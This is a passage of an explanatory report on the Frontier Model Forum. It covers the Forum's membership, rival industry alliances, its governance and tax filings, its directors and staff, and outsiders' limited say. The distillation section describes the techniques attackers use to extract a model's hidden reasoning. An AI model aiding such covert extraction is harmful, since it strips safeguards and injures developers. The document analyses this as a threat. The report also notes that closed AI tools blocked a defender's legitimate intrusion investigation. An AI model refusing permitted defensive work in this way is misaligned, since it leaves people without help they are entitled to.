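The Forum has not always applied its membership criteria strictly, since it admitted Amazon and Meta before either had published a framework. Zhipu could reasonably ask for the same treatment. The members could reply that the two American companies joined before the deadline they had accepted in Seoul, while Zhipu has missed it by well over a year. That would be a fair reason to refuse both Zhipu and Mistral, which made the same promise and has not kept it either.

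Publishing a framework might still not be enough for Zhipu, which has a legal problem that Mistral does not. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so companies generally need a licence to send it American goods, software or technology covered by export controls. The listing does not forbid Zhipu from attending meetings or reading published guidance, but American companies would need legal advice before exchanging unpublished technical information with it.

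### Distillation

In its work, the Forum treats Chinese developers mainly as a source of danger. It discusses them in connection with distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". AI companies regularly use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* (23 February 2026) treats distillation as legitimate when it takes place inside a company or under a permissive open-source licence. It calls distillation adversarial when someone covertly gathers a model's outputs, often against the developer's terms of use, to copy abilities they could not otherwise get. The Forum argues that this is a safety risk because the copy gains the original model's skills without its safeguards. A copy that is good at programming, for example, may help with cyber attacks that the original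 would refuse to assist.

The most valuable material is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it gives its answer. Developers usually hide the full version from users, but the brief describes several ways of getting at it:

- Ask the model to solve hard scientific problems step by step, and save each question with the reasoning and the answer.
- Give the model a draft piece of reasoning and ask it to criticise and improve it.
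- Have the model grade other answers and explain in detail how it arrived at the marks.

In a more elaborate method, the attacker trains a third program to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, then trains the student until the program can no longer tell them apart.

All of these have innocent uses, which makes detection difficult. A teacher may want a model to explain the marks it gives, and a researcher may ask it thousands of science questions. One company may see only a small part of an attacker's campaign when it is spread over several services, so competitors have a good reason to share information.

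The brief refers only to "malicious actors" and names no countries or companies. Two Forum members were more specific. Anthropic published its own report on distillation attacks the same day, and OpenAI had written to a congressional committee on China eleven days earlier. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says both companies identified DeepSeek as an attacker. The Forum may have left out names because its members' interests differ. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, have offered DeepSeek's models to their cloud customers.

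In April, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about copying by Chinese competitors. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) repeated the story the next day. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further, describing the plan as an announcement by the companies and including public reporting of Chinese efforts among its aims.

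Meserole's testimony in June supports the central claim but suggests the cooperation was more limited than the headlines implied. Meserole said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" under antitrust law even to discussing how to identify distillation. It had not discussed countermeasures. Some members were therefore helping each other recognise attempts at copying, but each company presumably still decided for itself whether to block an account or change a model.

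Meserole also used stronger language than the February brief, warning in the written testimony that "foreign rivals" could use distillation to speed up their own AI development and then use the results against the United States. DeepSeek appears in a footnote as a company that others have accused of distilling American models and whose model attackers have used. At the hearing, Meserole connected the shrinking gap between American and foreign models with the growth of a distillation industry, saying, "I don't think that those two facts are unrelated."

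That is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Chinese developers also have capable researchers who learn from published work. How much of the gap they closed by copying matters for membership because the Forum asks members to have the expertise to develop frontier models. A company that had only copied one might pass every benchmark and still lack that expertise.

Representative Vince Fong asked whether the United States needed a strategy for open-weight models. Meserole declined to answer because the Forum concentrates on safety and security rather than development, although one of its members had become known for open-weight models. Cable said that American companies use Chinese models because they perform best among the open ones, and that no American company offered an open-weight model at the frontier. He recommended building better American ones.

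### Law and security

Antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to do. If six companies agreed to refuse service to a seventh, they could face a complaint of illegal boycott. In his written testimony, Meserole asked the government for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

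Export controls are a more likely obstacle to Chinese membership than antitrust concerns, because they restrict what an American company can pass to a foreign one. Antitrust concerns also apply to cooperation among American companies, so they do not explain why the Forum has no Chinese members. However, the testimony does not cover foreign members, and neither Meserole nor the Forum has given export controls as the reason for their absence.

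There are also military worries. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all face American allegations that they support the Chinese military, which Zhipu and Alibaba deny. IAPS is concerned that Chinese companies are distilling American models into ones with possible military uses. Even if the allegations are false, an American company would find it hard to justify telling an accused company about its models' weaknesses.

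A Chinese member would also have a conflict of interest. If DeepSeek joined the discussions on distillation, the other members would be explaining their detection methods to a company that two of them had accused of the practice. The Forum could perhaps avoid this by admitting a company to its other work without showing it threat reports, because the information-sharing agreement is voluntary and separate from membership. So far all six members have signed it, and the Forum has not said whether it would accept a member that did not.

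### The rival groupings

Companies outside the Forum can join other groups, as some Forum members have. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched in December 2023, had more than 50 founding members, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, NASA, and universities such as Yale and Berkeley. It planned to share models, benchmarks and software tools and to offer training. The alliance was much broader than the Forum, but none of the seven developers in the table was a founding member.

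The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, attracted more of these developers. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists more than 120 partners, including Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI. Of the Forum's members, Amazon and Microsoft are also listed, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are not. Most of the other partners are software, cloud and security companies.

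The alliance aims to give people who defend computer systems open tools that they can inspect, change and run themselves. Its partners contribute products they have already built. Microsoft contributes a system in which several AI agents look for software flaws and debate whether they are real, and Hugging Face contributes a safer file format for storing model parameters. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, joined at the launch. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes the aim as making open models and the software around them safer to build and deploy.

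The alliance's work overlaps with the Forum's work on cyber threats, but the two organisations do different jobs. The alliance's announcement invites governments, companies and researchers to join, without setting conditions on frontier capability or safety reviews. Membership is therefore very weak evidence of how carefully a company tests its own models.

The announcement's main example is Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model after an intrusion. Closed AI tools had blocked the company's investigation because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. The alliance is large, has no capability test and praises a Chinese model, yet its partners do not include Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. This suggests that the Forum's criteria are probably not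 the main reason Chinese developers are outside the Forum. Politics and law seem a better explanation, though the companies may also not want to join.

### The case for a small Forum

The main argument for keeping the Forum small is confidentiality. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes its purpose as a "trusted and secure" way of exchanging information. Members tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and worrying capabilities. Until a developer fixes a jailbreak, anyone who has a description of how it works can use it, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

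Meserole made a related argument to Congress, saying that strengthening channels people already trust would be quicker and more effective than creating new institutions. He said those channels should carry a small amount of useful information rather than a large volume. OpenAI's Anna Makanju had also emphasized speed at the launch, and six companies can agree on a text faster than 120 can.

Members of a small group may also have more problems in common. A company whose model can find unknown flaws in major software has to decide who should get access to the model. Most of the alliance's 120 partners will never face that decision, so discussing it with all of them would waste a lot of time.

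But developers outside the Forum face similar problems. xAI's framework describes measures against the large-scale extraction of its models' reasoning, a threat the Forum covered in its distillation brief two months later. At the hearing, Meserole said that the information needed to counter distillation was spread across a "wide array of industry actors". Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, described another possible source of this information, a network of rented internet connections that Google disrupted in January 2026. More than 500 threat actors had been using it, some of them for distillation. The Forum's six member companies may be too few to gather the information they need.

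Confidentiality also does not matter for much of the Forum's output. The Forum publishes its briefs and technical reports, so letting Cohere or Nvidia help write them would not reveal any secrets.

### The case against

Critics of a small Forum can point to its members' influence over companies outside it. xAI already consults the Forum's practices in a framework it wrote partly to comply with Californian law, but it has no vote on those practices. Meserole told Congress that the Forum contributes to formal standards, and cited an American project to standardise frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI. If customers or regulators come to expect companies to follow such a standard, smaller companies will have to meet rules that their largest competitors helped to write.

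Nvidia and its partners have a similar worry about regulation. When announcing their alliance, Nvidia warned that blanket restrictions on open frontier models could concentrate power "in a few closed providers". The warning was not about the Forum, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people who run them need chips. But practices designed around closed models could also concentrate power if they assumed that a developer can always monitor its users or withdraw a model.

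The Forum's defenders can reply that its guidance is free and that nobody outside has to follow it. Its members have also tested more frontier models than anyone else, so writing the guidance without them would make little sense. Meta's membership gives open-weight developers some representation, though a company of its size may not share the concerns of Mistral or Cohere. These are good reasons for the six members to take part, but weaker reasons for denying everyone else a vote.

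The other objection is that the Forum leaves out the companies most likely to catch up with its members. Futurism noted in 2023 that Meta and Musk's new company were missing. Meta has since joined, but Chinese companies a few months behind are now among the closest followers.

Their absence can also weaken safety inside the Forum. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer concluded that developers need not apply their rules strictly "when competitors do not apply similar practices". Under such rules, a careless developer outside the Forum gives members a reason to relax their own precautions.

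Admitting that developer would help only if it then changed its behaviour, and the record of the Seoul commitments is not encouraging. Zhipu and Mistral signed them alongside the Forum's members, but neither company has published the framework it promised. Supporters of the Forum's current approach would rather begin with companies that already cooperate. FDD called sharing information on distillation a "strong first step". IAPS considered the industry's defences necessary but insufficient, and argued for targeted government help.

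The Forum could expand beyond six members without sharing everything with each new one, because its information-sharing agreement is separate from membership. It could let xAI, Nvidia or Cohere help write its public guidance and decide separately who receives threat reports. That would not solve the problem of DeepSeek, but it would answer much of the complaint that a few large companies are writing the rules for the rest.

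## Who controls the Forum, and who runs it?

The member firms control the Forum through its operating board, to which each appoints one director. A small staff under Chris Meserole, the executive director, does the daily work. The best evidence of how this arrangement works is the Forum's first Form 990, which covers July 2023 to June 2024. Siviq republishes the form's data, and the Forum must make the return itself available to the public for three years after filing. Anyone looking for the official copy will need the Forum's tax number, 93-3755892.

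### A business league

The founders incorporated the Forum in Delaware in 2023 as Frontier Model Forum Inc. Many American companies and non-profits incorporate there even if they operate elsewhere. The Forum's mailing address is in Palo Alto, California, and its phone number has a Washington area code.

For tax purposes the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, or business league, the category that includes trade associations. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Exemption requirements* describes a business league as an association of people or companies whose purpose is to promote their common business interest. A league must try to improve conditions in a whole line of business, cannot pass its earnings to private individuals or shareholders, and needs meaningful support from its members.

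Safety work can fit this purpose, because an accident at one company can hurt the whole industry. The IRS also accepts activities that advance "the interests of the community". The Frontier Model Forum says on its website that it provides public benefits related to AI safety and security. Its tax status allows that but does not require the Forum to put the public ahead of the industry.

The IRS warns in its audit guide that a business league may also lose its tax exemption if services to individual members become its main activity. The Forum's threat reports, which go only to companies that have signed its information-sharing agreement, look more like such a service than its public guidance does. They would probably threaten its exemption only if they came to dominate the Forum's work, and there is no sign of that.

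If the Forum were a 501(c)(3) charity, it would have to serve a public purpose, such as education or scientific research, and any benefit to private companies would have to be incidental. It could not take part in election campaigns and could do only limited lobbying. The law allows a business league to lobby, although the Forum has a policy against it. Charities also face a special tax when insiders take more from the organisation than they give it, for example through an inflated salary. The IRS instructions for Form 990 list the kinds of organisation subject to that tax, and business leagues are not among them.

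The legal purpose matters when directors have to choose between the interests of the public and the industry. Suppose the staff drafted a report that would help the public but embarrass all six companies. A charity's board would find it hard to justify withholding the report for that reason. The Forum's board could argue that withholding it served the members' common interest, unless the Forum's founding documents, which it has not published, set a stricter purpose.

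### One company, one director

In the return, the Forum reported a single class of voting members, each with the right to appoint one director. In this part of the form, a "member" is anyone, including a company, with a right to take part in the organisation's governance. The voting members are therefore the member firms. They have equal rights, so Anthropic appoints as many directors as Microsoft, and no single firm can outvote the others.

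Some of the companies are major investors in others: Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. If the investors voted with the companies they had put money into, two groups would hold five of the six seats. There is no evidence that they do, and the investors also compete with these companies.

The Forum reported that no governance decisions needed its members' approval. The IRS's examples of such decisions include removing directors and dissolving the organisation. On paper, the companies choose the board and leave the decisions to it. But the board has little real independence from them, because each company's director is also its employee.

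The Forum's description of these rights is not quite clear. The Forum wrote that voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members" and that each can appoint one member of the board. Since the question was about the board, "members" probably means directors in both places. Read literally, the first part could also mean that existing member firms choose new ones, which would confirm that they decide on applications. The sentence ends with a comma, so some of the explanation may be missing.

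The voting rules would show much more about who controls the Forum than the number of seats does. If decisions require unanimity, any company can block a report or a new member. If a simple majority is enough, the Forum can publish guidance that one or two of its members oppose. The Forum has not said which rule it uses, what happens in a tie, or whether a company can recall its director at any time.

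These rules are probably in the bylaws. Federal tax law requires a non-profit to make its bylaws public only if it included them in a public document, such as an application for tax exemption. The Forum said in its return that its tax forms were available on request. If it filed such an application and attached its bylaws, anyone who requests the application should receive them.

### What "independent" means

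The Forum reported five voting directors on 30 June 2024 and classed four of them as "independent", though all four were almost certainly employees of the founding companies. The return lists four company representatives who were then serving, as well as Meserole, whom the Forum marked as both a director and an officer. Meserole was therefore probably the fifth voting director, and the one who did not count as independent.

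The Forum did not choose this meaning of the word. According to the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI*, organisations must use the definition in the form's instructions, which may differ from the one they use elsewhere. A director is independent only if all of these conditions hold throughout the tax year:

- The organisation and its related organisations did not pay the director as an officer or employee. Nor did anyone else pay the director for services to them, if the form requires that pay to appear in the return.
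- The director did not earn more than $10,000 from them as a contractor.
- Neither the director nor a family member took part in certain transactions with the organisation that the form requires it to report, such as large business deals.
- Neither the director nor a family member took part in similar transactions with a related organisation.

An employee of Anthropic or Google can meet all four conditions, including the one on pay. The company pays the director's salary, including for any working time spent on the Forum. But the Forum reported that none of its directors had received pay from an outside organisation for services to the Forum, so it evidently treated the salaries as pay for their ordinary jobs. The instructions also state that benefits a director receives simply as a member of a 501(c)(6) organisation do not end the director's independence.

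The tax test is meant to identify people who might use their position to take money from the organisation, not people who are independent of the industry. Meserole failed it because the Forum paid him. In the everyday sense, he was the most independent of the five, since he was the only one who did not work for a member firm, but his job depended on a board on which the companies had four of the five votes.

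It is unclear whether Meserole still has a vote. The Frontier Model Forum named six board members in its December 2025 annual report, one from each company, and did not include him. He may have given up his seat, or the report may list only the companies' representatives. The Forum's description of its board as "made up of representatives from its member organizations" does not settle the matter, because the Forum was already using it in September 2024, less than three months after the end of a tax year in which Meserole appears as a director. If he still votes, the board has seven votes and is less likely to tie.

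### The directors

The table shows the directors at two dates. Job titles for the first year are included where the Forum's early announcements give them.

| Company | July 2023 to June 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jack Clark, to October 2023; Michael Sellitto | Michael Sellitto, Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Nicklas Lundblad | Owen Larter, Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
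| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Natasha Crampton, Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Anna Makanju, Vice President of Global Affairs | Sasha Baker, Head of National Security Policy |
| Amazon | None listed | Nicole Foster, Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Meta | None listed | Polina Zvyagina, Director of AI Policy and Governance |

The return lists the directors without their employers. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, held that company's seat before Sellitto. Makanju worked for OpenAI and Crampton for Microsoft, so Google must have appointed Lundblad.

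Amazon and Meta joined about six weeks before the tax year ended, and the return lists nobody from either company, so they had apparently not yet appointed directors. By December 2025 both had done so, and OpenAI and Google had changed theirs, so only Crampton and Sellitto are listed at both dates.

Sellitto, Larter, Zvyagina and Baker, four of the six directors in the 2025 report, clearly work on policy or public affairs. Crampton's title suggests responsibility for how Microsoft develops and uses AI. Foster's title names a part of Amazon's business but does not make clear what Foster does there. None of the six titles suggests that its holder runs a safety research team, secures a company's models or decides when to release one.

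Appointing policy staff makes sense because much of the Forum's work is agreeing on public guidance, contributing to standards and explaining the companies' practices to governments. Policy staff know what their company has promised and can get its approval for a joint text. They do not need to write the technical parts, because specialists in working groups do that. The group on biological risks, for example, includes experts from outside the member firms and meets either every two months or twice a month (the annual report uses the word "bi-monthly").

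Directors whose job is to manage relations with governments may judge a project partly by its effect on those relations. They may support a report that presents the industry as responsible more readily than one showing that several companies have weak safeguards. A director from a safety team might have different priorities, but would still work for a member firm. The Forum does not publish the board's minutes, so outsiders cannot check whether the directors' jobs have affected its decisions.

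The Forum's directors do not run its member companies. The companies chose Dario Amodei, Brad Smith, Kent Walker and Anna Makanju to speak for them at the launch, but of the four, only Makanju joined the board. A director who wanted their company to change how it tests or releases its models would usually have to persuade more senior colleagues. The board can direct the Forum's work, but the companies probably make their most important safety decisions elsewhere.

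### Changes in 2026

The Forum does not seem to have announced any change of directors in 2026. This is only weak evidence that the board has stayed the same, because it did not list Baker's or Larter's appointment among its news either.

Three of the directors, Larter, Crampton and Baker, still had essentially the same jobs when the Frontier Model Forum released its rating system for jailbreaks in 2026, and the announcement quoted them. It also quoted Hart Rossman, a vice president of security at Amazon Web Services, and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public affairs, neither of whom was on the board in the 2025 report. They may have replaced Foster and Sellitto, but the announcement does not identify anyone as a director. A company can choose any employee to comment on a project, and Rossman's job made him an obvious choice for one on cyber security.

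### Chris Meserole

The four founders announced Meserole's appointment as the first executive director, along with the AI Safety Fund, on 25 October 2023, three months after they launched the Forum. McKay, in *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director*, reported the appointment as a joint announcement by the companies.

Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, where he directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative and was a fellow in the foreign policy programme. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, his background is in computational social science and interpretable machine learning, the effort to make a model's decisions understandable to people. He had published and testified on the use of AI for surveillance and repression. He had also organised unofficial talks between American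 and Chinese experts on AI and national security, focused on safety and testing.

Meserole had already worked with another industry safety body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which social media companies had set up. There he helped lead an international group, with members from different sectors, on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism. He was also a member of the advisory network of the Christchurch Call, an initiative of governments and technology companies against terrorist content online.

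Meserole's biography lists no job at an AI company. That background gave him some distance from the four competitors that appointed him, and his experience suited an organisation that has to deal with governments and researchers as well as companies. It also means the Forum depends on its staff and members for first-hand knowledge of building frontier models.

According to ExecutiveBiz's *Chris Meserole Named Frontier Model Forum Executive Director*, Meserole was appointed to help the Forum advance safety research, identify best practices and share knowledge with academics and policymakers. He has since become its main public representative. He testified to Congress in June 2026 that he had joined because more powerful models would require trusted channels for passing information from the industry to the public and policymakers. He still held the post in September 2026.

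Meserole is also the corporation's secretary. In its first return, the Forum estimated that he worked 40 hours a week and each of the other directors one hour. The Forum sent the directors regular updates, but they must have relied heavily on Meserole to decide which problems needed their attention and to prepare the options.

The companies have the final say over the Forum, while Meserole probably has considerable influence over what it does from week to week. He can propose projects, choose staff and find wording that six competitors will accept. He would find it much harder to take the Forum in a direction most of the companies opposed, since their directors could reject the work or replace him.

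### The staff

Meserole was the Forum's only employee for about five months, until it hired a second in March 2024. The return lists one employee, but this figure probably covers calendar year 2023. Wages for staff other than Meserole came to $80,833 by the end of June 2024. Over four months, that is a rate of about $240,000 a year, so the Forum probably had only two or three other employees by then.

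The Forum gave no staff numbers in its December 2025 annual report. Its operating revenue for the 2025 financial year was $3 million, which had to cover salaries and other costs. It is unlikely to have employed more than about a dozen specialists on that income, and may well have employed fewer.

Laura Courchesne is the Forum's managing director. *Dr. Laura Courchesne*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says she oversees information sharing, including intelligence about threats, and works with AI companies on biological, nuclear, cyber and security risks. She previously co-founded and directed a research centre on AI, data and conflict, where she built tools for analysing influence operations. She has studied Russian disinformation and cyber operations in Ukraine, and the Taliban's use of social media.

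It makes sense for someone on the Forum's own staff to oversee information sharing, because a company may be reluctant to describe a weakness in its model if a competitor's employee manages the exchange. Courchesne works for the Forum rather than for any of the competing companies, although those companies fund it.

The staff also took over direct management of the AI Safety Fund after the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that originally ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. With so few employees, the Forum has to rely on experts from the member firms for much of its technical work. This gives the companies influence over its publications, both through their specialists, who help write the guidance, and through their directors, who oversee the Forum.

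### Internal policies

At the end of its first tax year, the Forum had a written policy on conflicts of interest. Every director must sign a statement each year confirming that they have read and understood the policy and agreed to follow it. Certain people must also disclose financial interests and family relationships that could cause a conflict. The Forum said it regularly monitored and enforced the policy.

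Organisations are also supposed to explain on the form who decides whether a conflict exists and what restrictions apply to the person involved. The Forum described only the yearly statements, so it is unclear from its answer whether a director with a conflict has to leave the discussion or can still vote.

Under the IRS's definition, a conflict of interest arises when someone in authority could benefit financially from a decision, either directly or through a relative or a closely associated business. Having duties to two organisations does not count without a significant financial interest. It is therefore not entirely clear whether the definition covers the most common situation on the Forum's board. Suppose the directors are discussing security guidance that would be cheap for one company to follow and expensive for another. The directors from both companies have employers with money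 at stake, and may own shares in them.

If the Forum treated every case like this as a conflict, hardly anyone could vote on its most important work. The policy probably deals with narrower problems, such as hiring a director's relative or buying services from a director's business. It helps prevent people from enriching themselves, but probably does little to stop directors from favouring the employers they are on the board to represent.

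The Forum also reported that "independent persons" used data on comparable jobs to set Meserole's salary and that the board kept a record. Under the IRS rules, those persons could include the companies' directors, as long as they had no personal stake in the salary.

The Forum reported to the IRS that it kept minutes for its board and for committees that could act on the board's behalf. The IRS tells organisations without such committees to answer no to the question about committee minutes, so the Forum evidently had at least one. That committee probably had a limited task, because the Forum would have had to describe one with broad powers and did not.

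The Forum did not have a whistleblower policy or a policy on keeping and destroying documents. A whistleblower policy sets out where staff and volunteers can report illegal conduct or breaches of the organisation's rules, and protects them from retaliation. It would apply to the Forum's own affairs and would not normally protect an engineer at OpenAI or Meta who wanted to report a problem there. A document policy sets out who must keep which records, for how long, and how to destroy them.

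Federal tax law generally does not require either policy, and the IRS says the right policies depend partly on an organisation's size. With only a few employees, the Forum could reasonably have put other tasks first. The gaps would matter more now that it runs its information-sharing channel, because it needs clear rules on who keeps the companies' reports and when to delete them. Its staff also need a safe way to speak up if someone misuses those reports.

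The Forum may have adopted both policies since June 2024. It has to report whether it did in its return for the following tax year, which was due by May 2026 even with an extension.

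## What say do outsiders have?

Outsiders can advise the Forum but have no vote. The member firms appoint its directors, and the advisory board that the founders promised in 2023 has never appeared in public. Outside experts join some of the Forum's working groups and speak at its events. Anyone can send written comments on one of its documents until 21 December 2026. The Forum decides whom to invite and which advice to follow.

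### The missing advisory board

In their original announcement, reprinted as *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, the founders promised an advisory board to help guide the Forum's "strategy and priorities". They repeated the promise three months later in the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, again expecting to set up the board "over the coming months". In the Forum's review of 2023, Meserole wrote that the advisers would "help shape the FMF's future work and research" and that the Forum would announce their names in 2024.

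The Frontier Model Forum did not go on to name the advisory board's members. In August 2024 it published a long account of its progress and plans that did not mention the board. In September, however, its website still described a coming "global advisory board" of leaders from across the field, "including academia and civil society".

This version was more specific about who the advisers would be, but it gave them a smaller role. In 2023 they were going to guide the Forum's strategy, but now its work would be "informed by" them. An adviser on strategy could ask why the Forum concentrates on weapons and cyber attacks rather than, say, fraud, while one who only informs the work might only comment on a draft about weapons.

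By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had removed the sentence about the advisory board from its website. It kept the preceding sentence, on the executive director and the operating board, so the removal was probably deliberate. Its *Annual Report* of December 2025 names all six directors but does not mention an advisory board.

The Forum has never publicly announced the board's creation, listed its members or explained why the plan disappeared. Its dated list of publications and news contained nothing about the board as of September 2026. Meserole may still consult people privately, or the companies may have recruited a board and kept its membership confidential. But a secret board could not reassure the public, which was presumably one reason to promise seats to civil society.

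Geeky Gadgets (2023) noted at the launch that the founders also intended to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design. By May 2024, the Forum's website referred to consulting them on its "work" rather than its design. Meserole reported meeting "top voices from civil society and academia" in late 2023, but the Forum has not published who they were, what they recommended, or whether it changed anything as a result.

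### Working groups

Outside experts seem to have more influence on the Forum's biology work than on its other work. In 2024 the Forum had an internal group of biosafety experts and held separate workshops with specialists from universities, industry and government. Outsiders later joined the regular working group, whose meetings helped inform three briefs. These cover how to classify tests of a model's biological abilities, how widely to share the results, and how capable a model must be before it needs further testing or stronger safeguards.

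The Forum's other groups are less open. When the Forum described its work on cyber threats and on the security of its members' models in August 2024, it mentioned only internal experts. Its annual report does not mention outside participants in those groups either. The Forum did, however, draw on workshops and interviews with both insiders and outsiders for its first brief on safety evaluations.

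An expert in a working group can have real influence, for example by showing that a proposed test measures the wrong thing. But the Forum chooses the experts, does not name them in its annual report, and has not said they have any right to approve or block the final text.

Outsiders' input matters most when the companies' interests differ from the public's. In its brief on sharing test results, the Forum sorts information into three tiers: what developers should tell everyone, what they should tell only trusted experts, and what they should keep private. The Forum describes this approach as preliminary thinking "across FMF member firms". Journalists or consumer groups might draw the lines differently, even though biosafety experts may well agree that some results are too dangerous to publish. The Forum does not report asking any journalists or consumer groups.

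### Public events and other people's meetings

During the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Forum hosted a side event on safety frameworks and steps toward common global standards. The annual report names ten panellists but not their employers. At least one, Chris Painter of METR, came from outside the member firms. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A panel lets critics raise objections with the companies publicly, but nobody has to act on them.

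The Forum also attends meetings that other organisations run. In the first half of 2024 it took part in a hearing of the US National AI Advisory Committee and a meeting of an OECD group on AI governance. At these meetings outsiders set the agenda and can ask questions the Forum might not raise itself, but they have no authority over its answers or later work.

The Frontier Model Forum called multi-stakeholder processes "vital for developing safe and trustworthy AI" when it joined the US government's AI safety consortium that February. On its home page in August 2026, it still promised to "work across academia, civil society, industry and government". The Forum takes part in such processes but has not adopted one for its own governance.

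### The comment period

The most open channel for outsiders is the consultation on the Forum's rating system for jailbreaks. The Forum has invited outside experts and organisations to email comments by 21 December 2026. Ferreira covered the release on 10 November, so people have had about six weeks to respond.

Anyone can comment without an invitation, which is a clear improvement on the working groups. But the Forum asked for comments only after releasing version 1.0, when its members had already settled the basic method. It will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and include whatever it considers relevant in an updated version. The member firms therefore get a second chance to shape the text, this time after seeing outsiders' objections.

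In its invitation, the Forum did not promise to publish the comments or explain why it rejected any. An American government agency that makes a binding rule generally has to respond to significant comments, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency does not. The Forum has no such duty, which is normal for a private organisation publishing voluntary guidance. It could still publish a short reply to the main objections, so people could judge whether it had taken those objections seriously.

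By September 2026, the Forum had published five of its own responses to US government consultations, on subjects such as AI agents and the misuse of biological models.

### Grants and threat reports

The Forum's founders and several philanthropists paid for the AI Safety Fund, which supports research. The Meridian Institute was originally to run it with help from a committee of independent experts, people from AI companies and experienced grantmakers. This gave outsiders some influence over which research received money, but not over the Forum. The Forum now manages the fund itself and does not mention the committee in its annual report. It is unclear whether the committee still exists.

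Outsiders may also gain access to some of the Forum's confidential information. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes successful exchanges among member firms and a planned trial with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". The Forum also hoped to set up channels with governments and others "as needed", and to share some material that is too sensitive to publish. Independent researchers could learn a lot from such material, but receiving it would not give them a say in how the Forum uses it.

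### What outsiders can see

People outside the Forum can read its conclusions much more easily than they can find out how it reached them.

| Item | Public? | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Yes | 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by September 2026 |
| Annual report | Yes | Directors' names, activities, grants and summary finances |
| Tax return | Yes | Detailed figures and answers on governance for the year to June 2024 |
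| Charter | Not published | The founders promised one in 2023 |
| Bylaws | Not published | The tax return describes how members appoint directors |
| Board minutes | Not published | The Forum reported that it keeps them |
| Votes | Not published | Neither the voting rule nor any results |
| Membership applications | Not published | Only the criteria and the names of successful applicants |

Besides the tax documents the Forum must provide on request, outsiders can buy a copy of its certificate of incorporation from Delaware, though such certificates can be very brief.

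In the tax return that Siviq reproduces, the Forum did not say how the public could obtain its conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements. It also reported that no independent accountant had audited or reviewed its accounts for that year.

Few private organisations publish their board minutes, and competitors may discuss security problems more openly if they know their words will stay private. There is also reason to keep applications private, since they could contain details of an unreleased model. But the Forum could publish its bylaws with very little risk to its members, because rules on voting, appointing directors and expelling members would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Publishing them could show outsiders whether one company can block a report.

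### A board with outside seats

The Partnership on AI, an older non-profit that the Forum's founders praised but did not use, gives outsiders formal power. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. The board began with six of each. The company directors came from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google (sharing a seat with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft.

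If everyone on an evenly divided board votes, neither the companies nor the outsiders can form a majority without at least one vote from the other side. The outsiders can take part in approving the organisation's strategy and deciding which partners to admit, decisions that the Forum leaves to its member firms or their directors.

The Partnership also bars its directors from deciding the findings or recommendations of individual research projects, though they approve the overall research plan. This is meant to stop a company from changing a conclusion that would hurt its profits. The Forum has not described a similar limit on its directors' control over its publications.

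The Partnership on AI announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* that it planned to expand its board to 18 directors and open the company seats to businesses other than the founders. It has since appointed directors from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation, Brown University and the University of Pretoria. Its new chair and vice chairs come from the media, finance and the non-profit sector.

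Four of the Forum's six members (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) helped to found the Partnership on AI, so they have already accepted a board on which companies do not have a majority. The Partnership had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to its *Annual Report* (2025), and works on a wide range of social questions. The Forum, by contrast, handles reports of unfixed weaknesses in its members' models, so the four companies might reasonably refuse such a board there. But outside directors would not need to see those reports to vote on the Forum's strategy or public guidance.

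An outside director can have an equal vote on what an organisation recommends but no power over what Amazon or Google does with the recommendation. The human rights group Access Now left the Partnership in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of its member companies.

### Would advisers make a difference?

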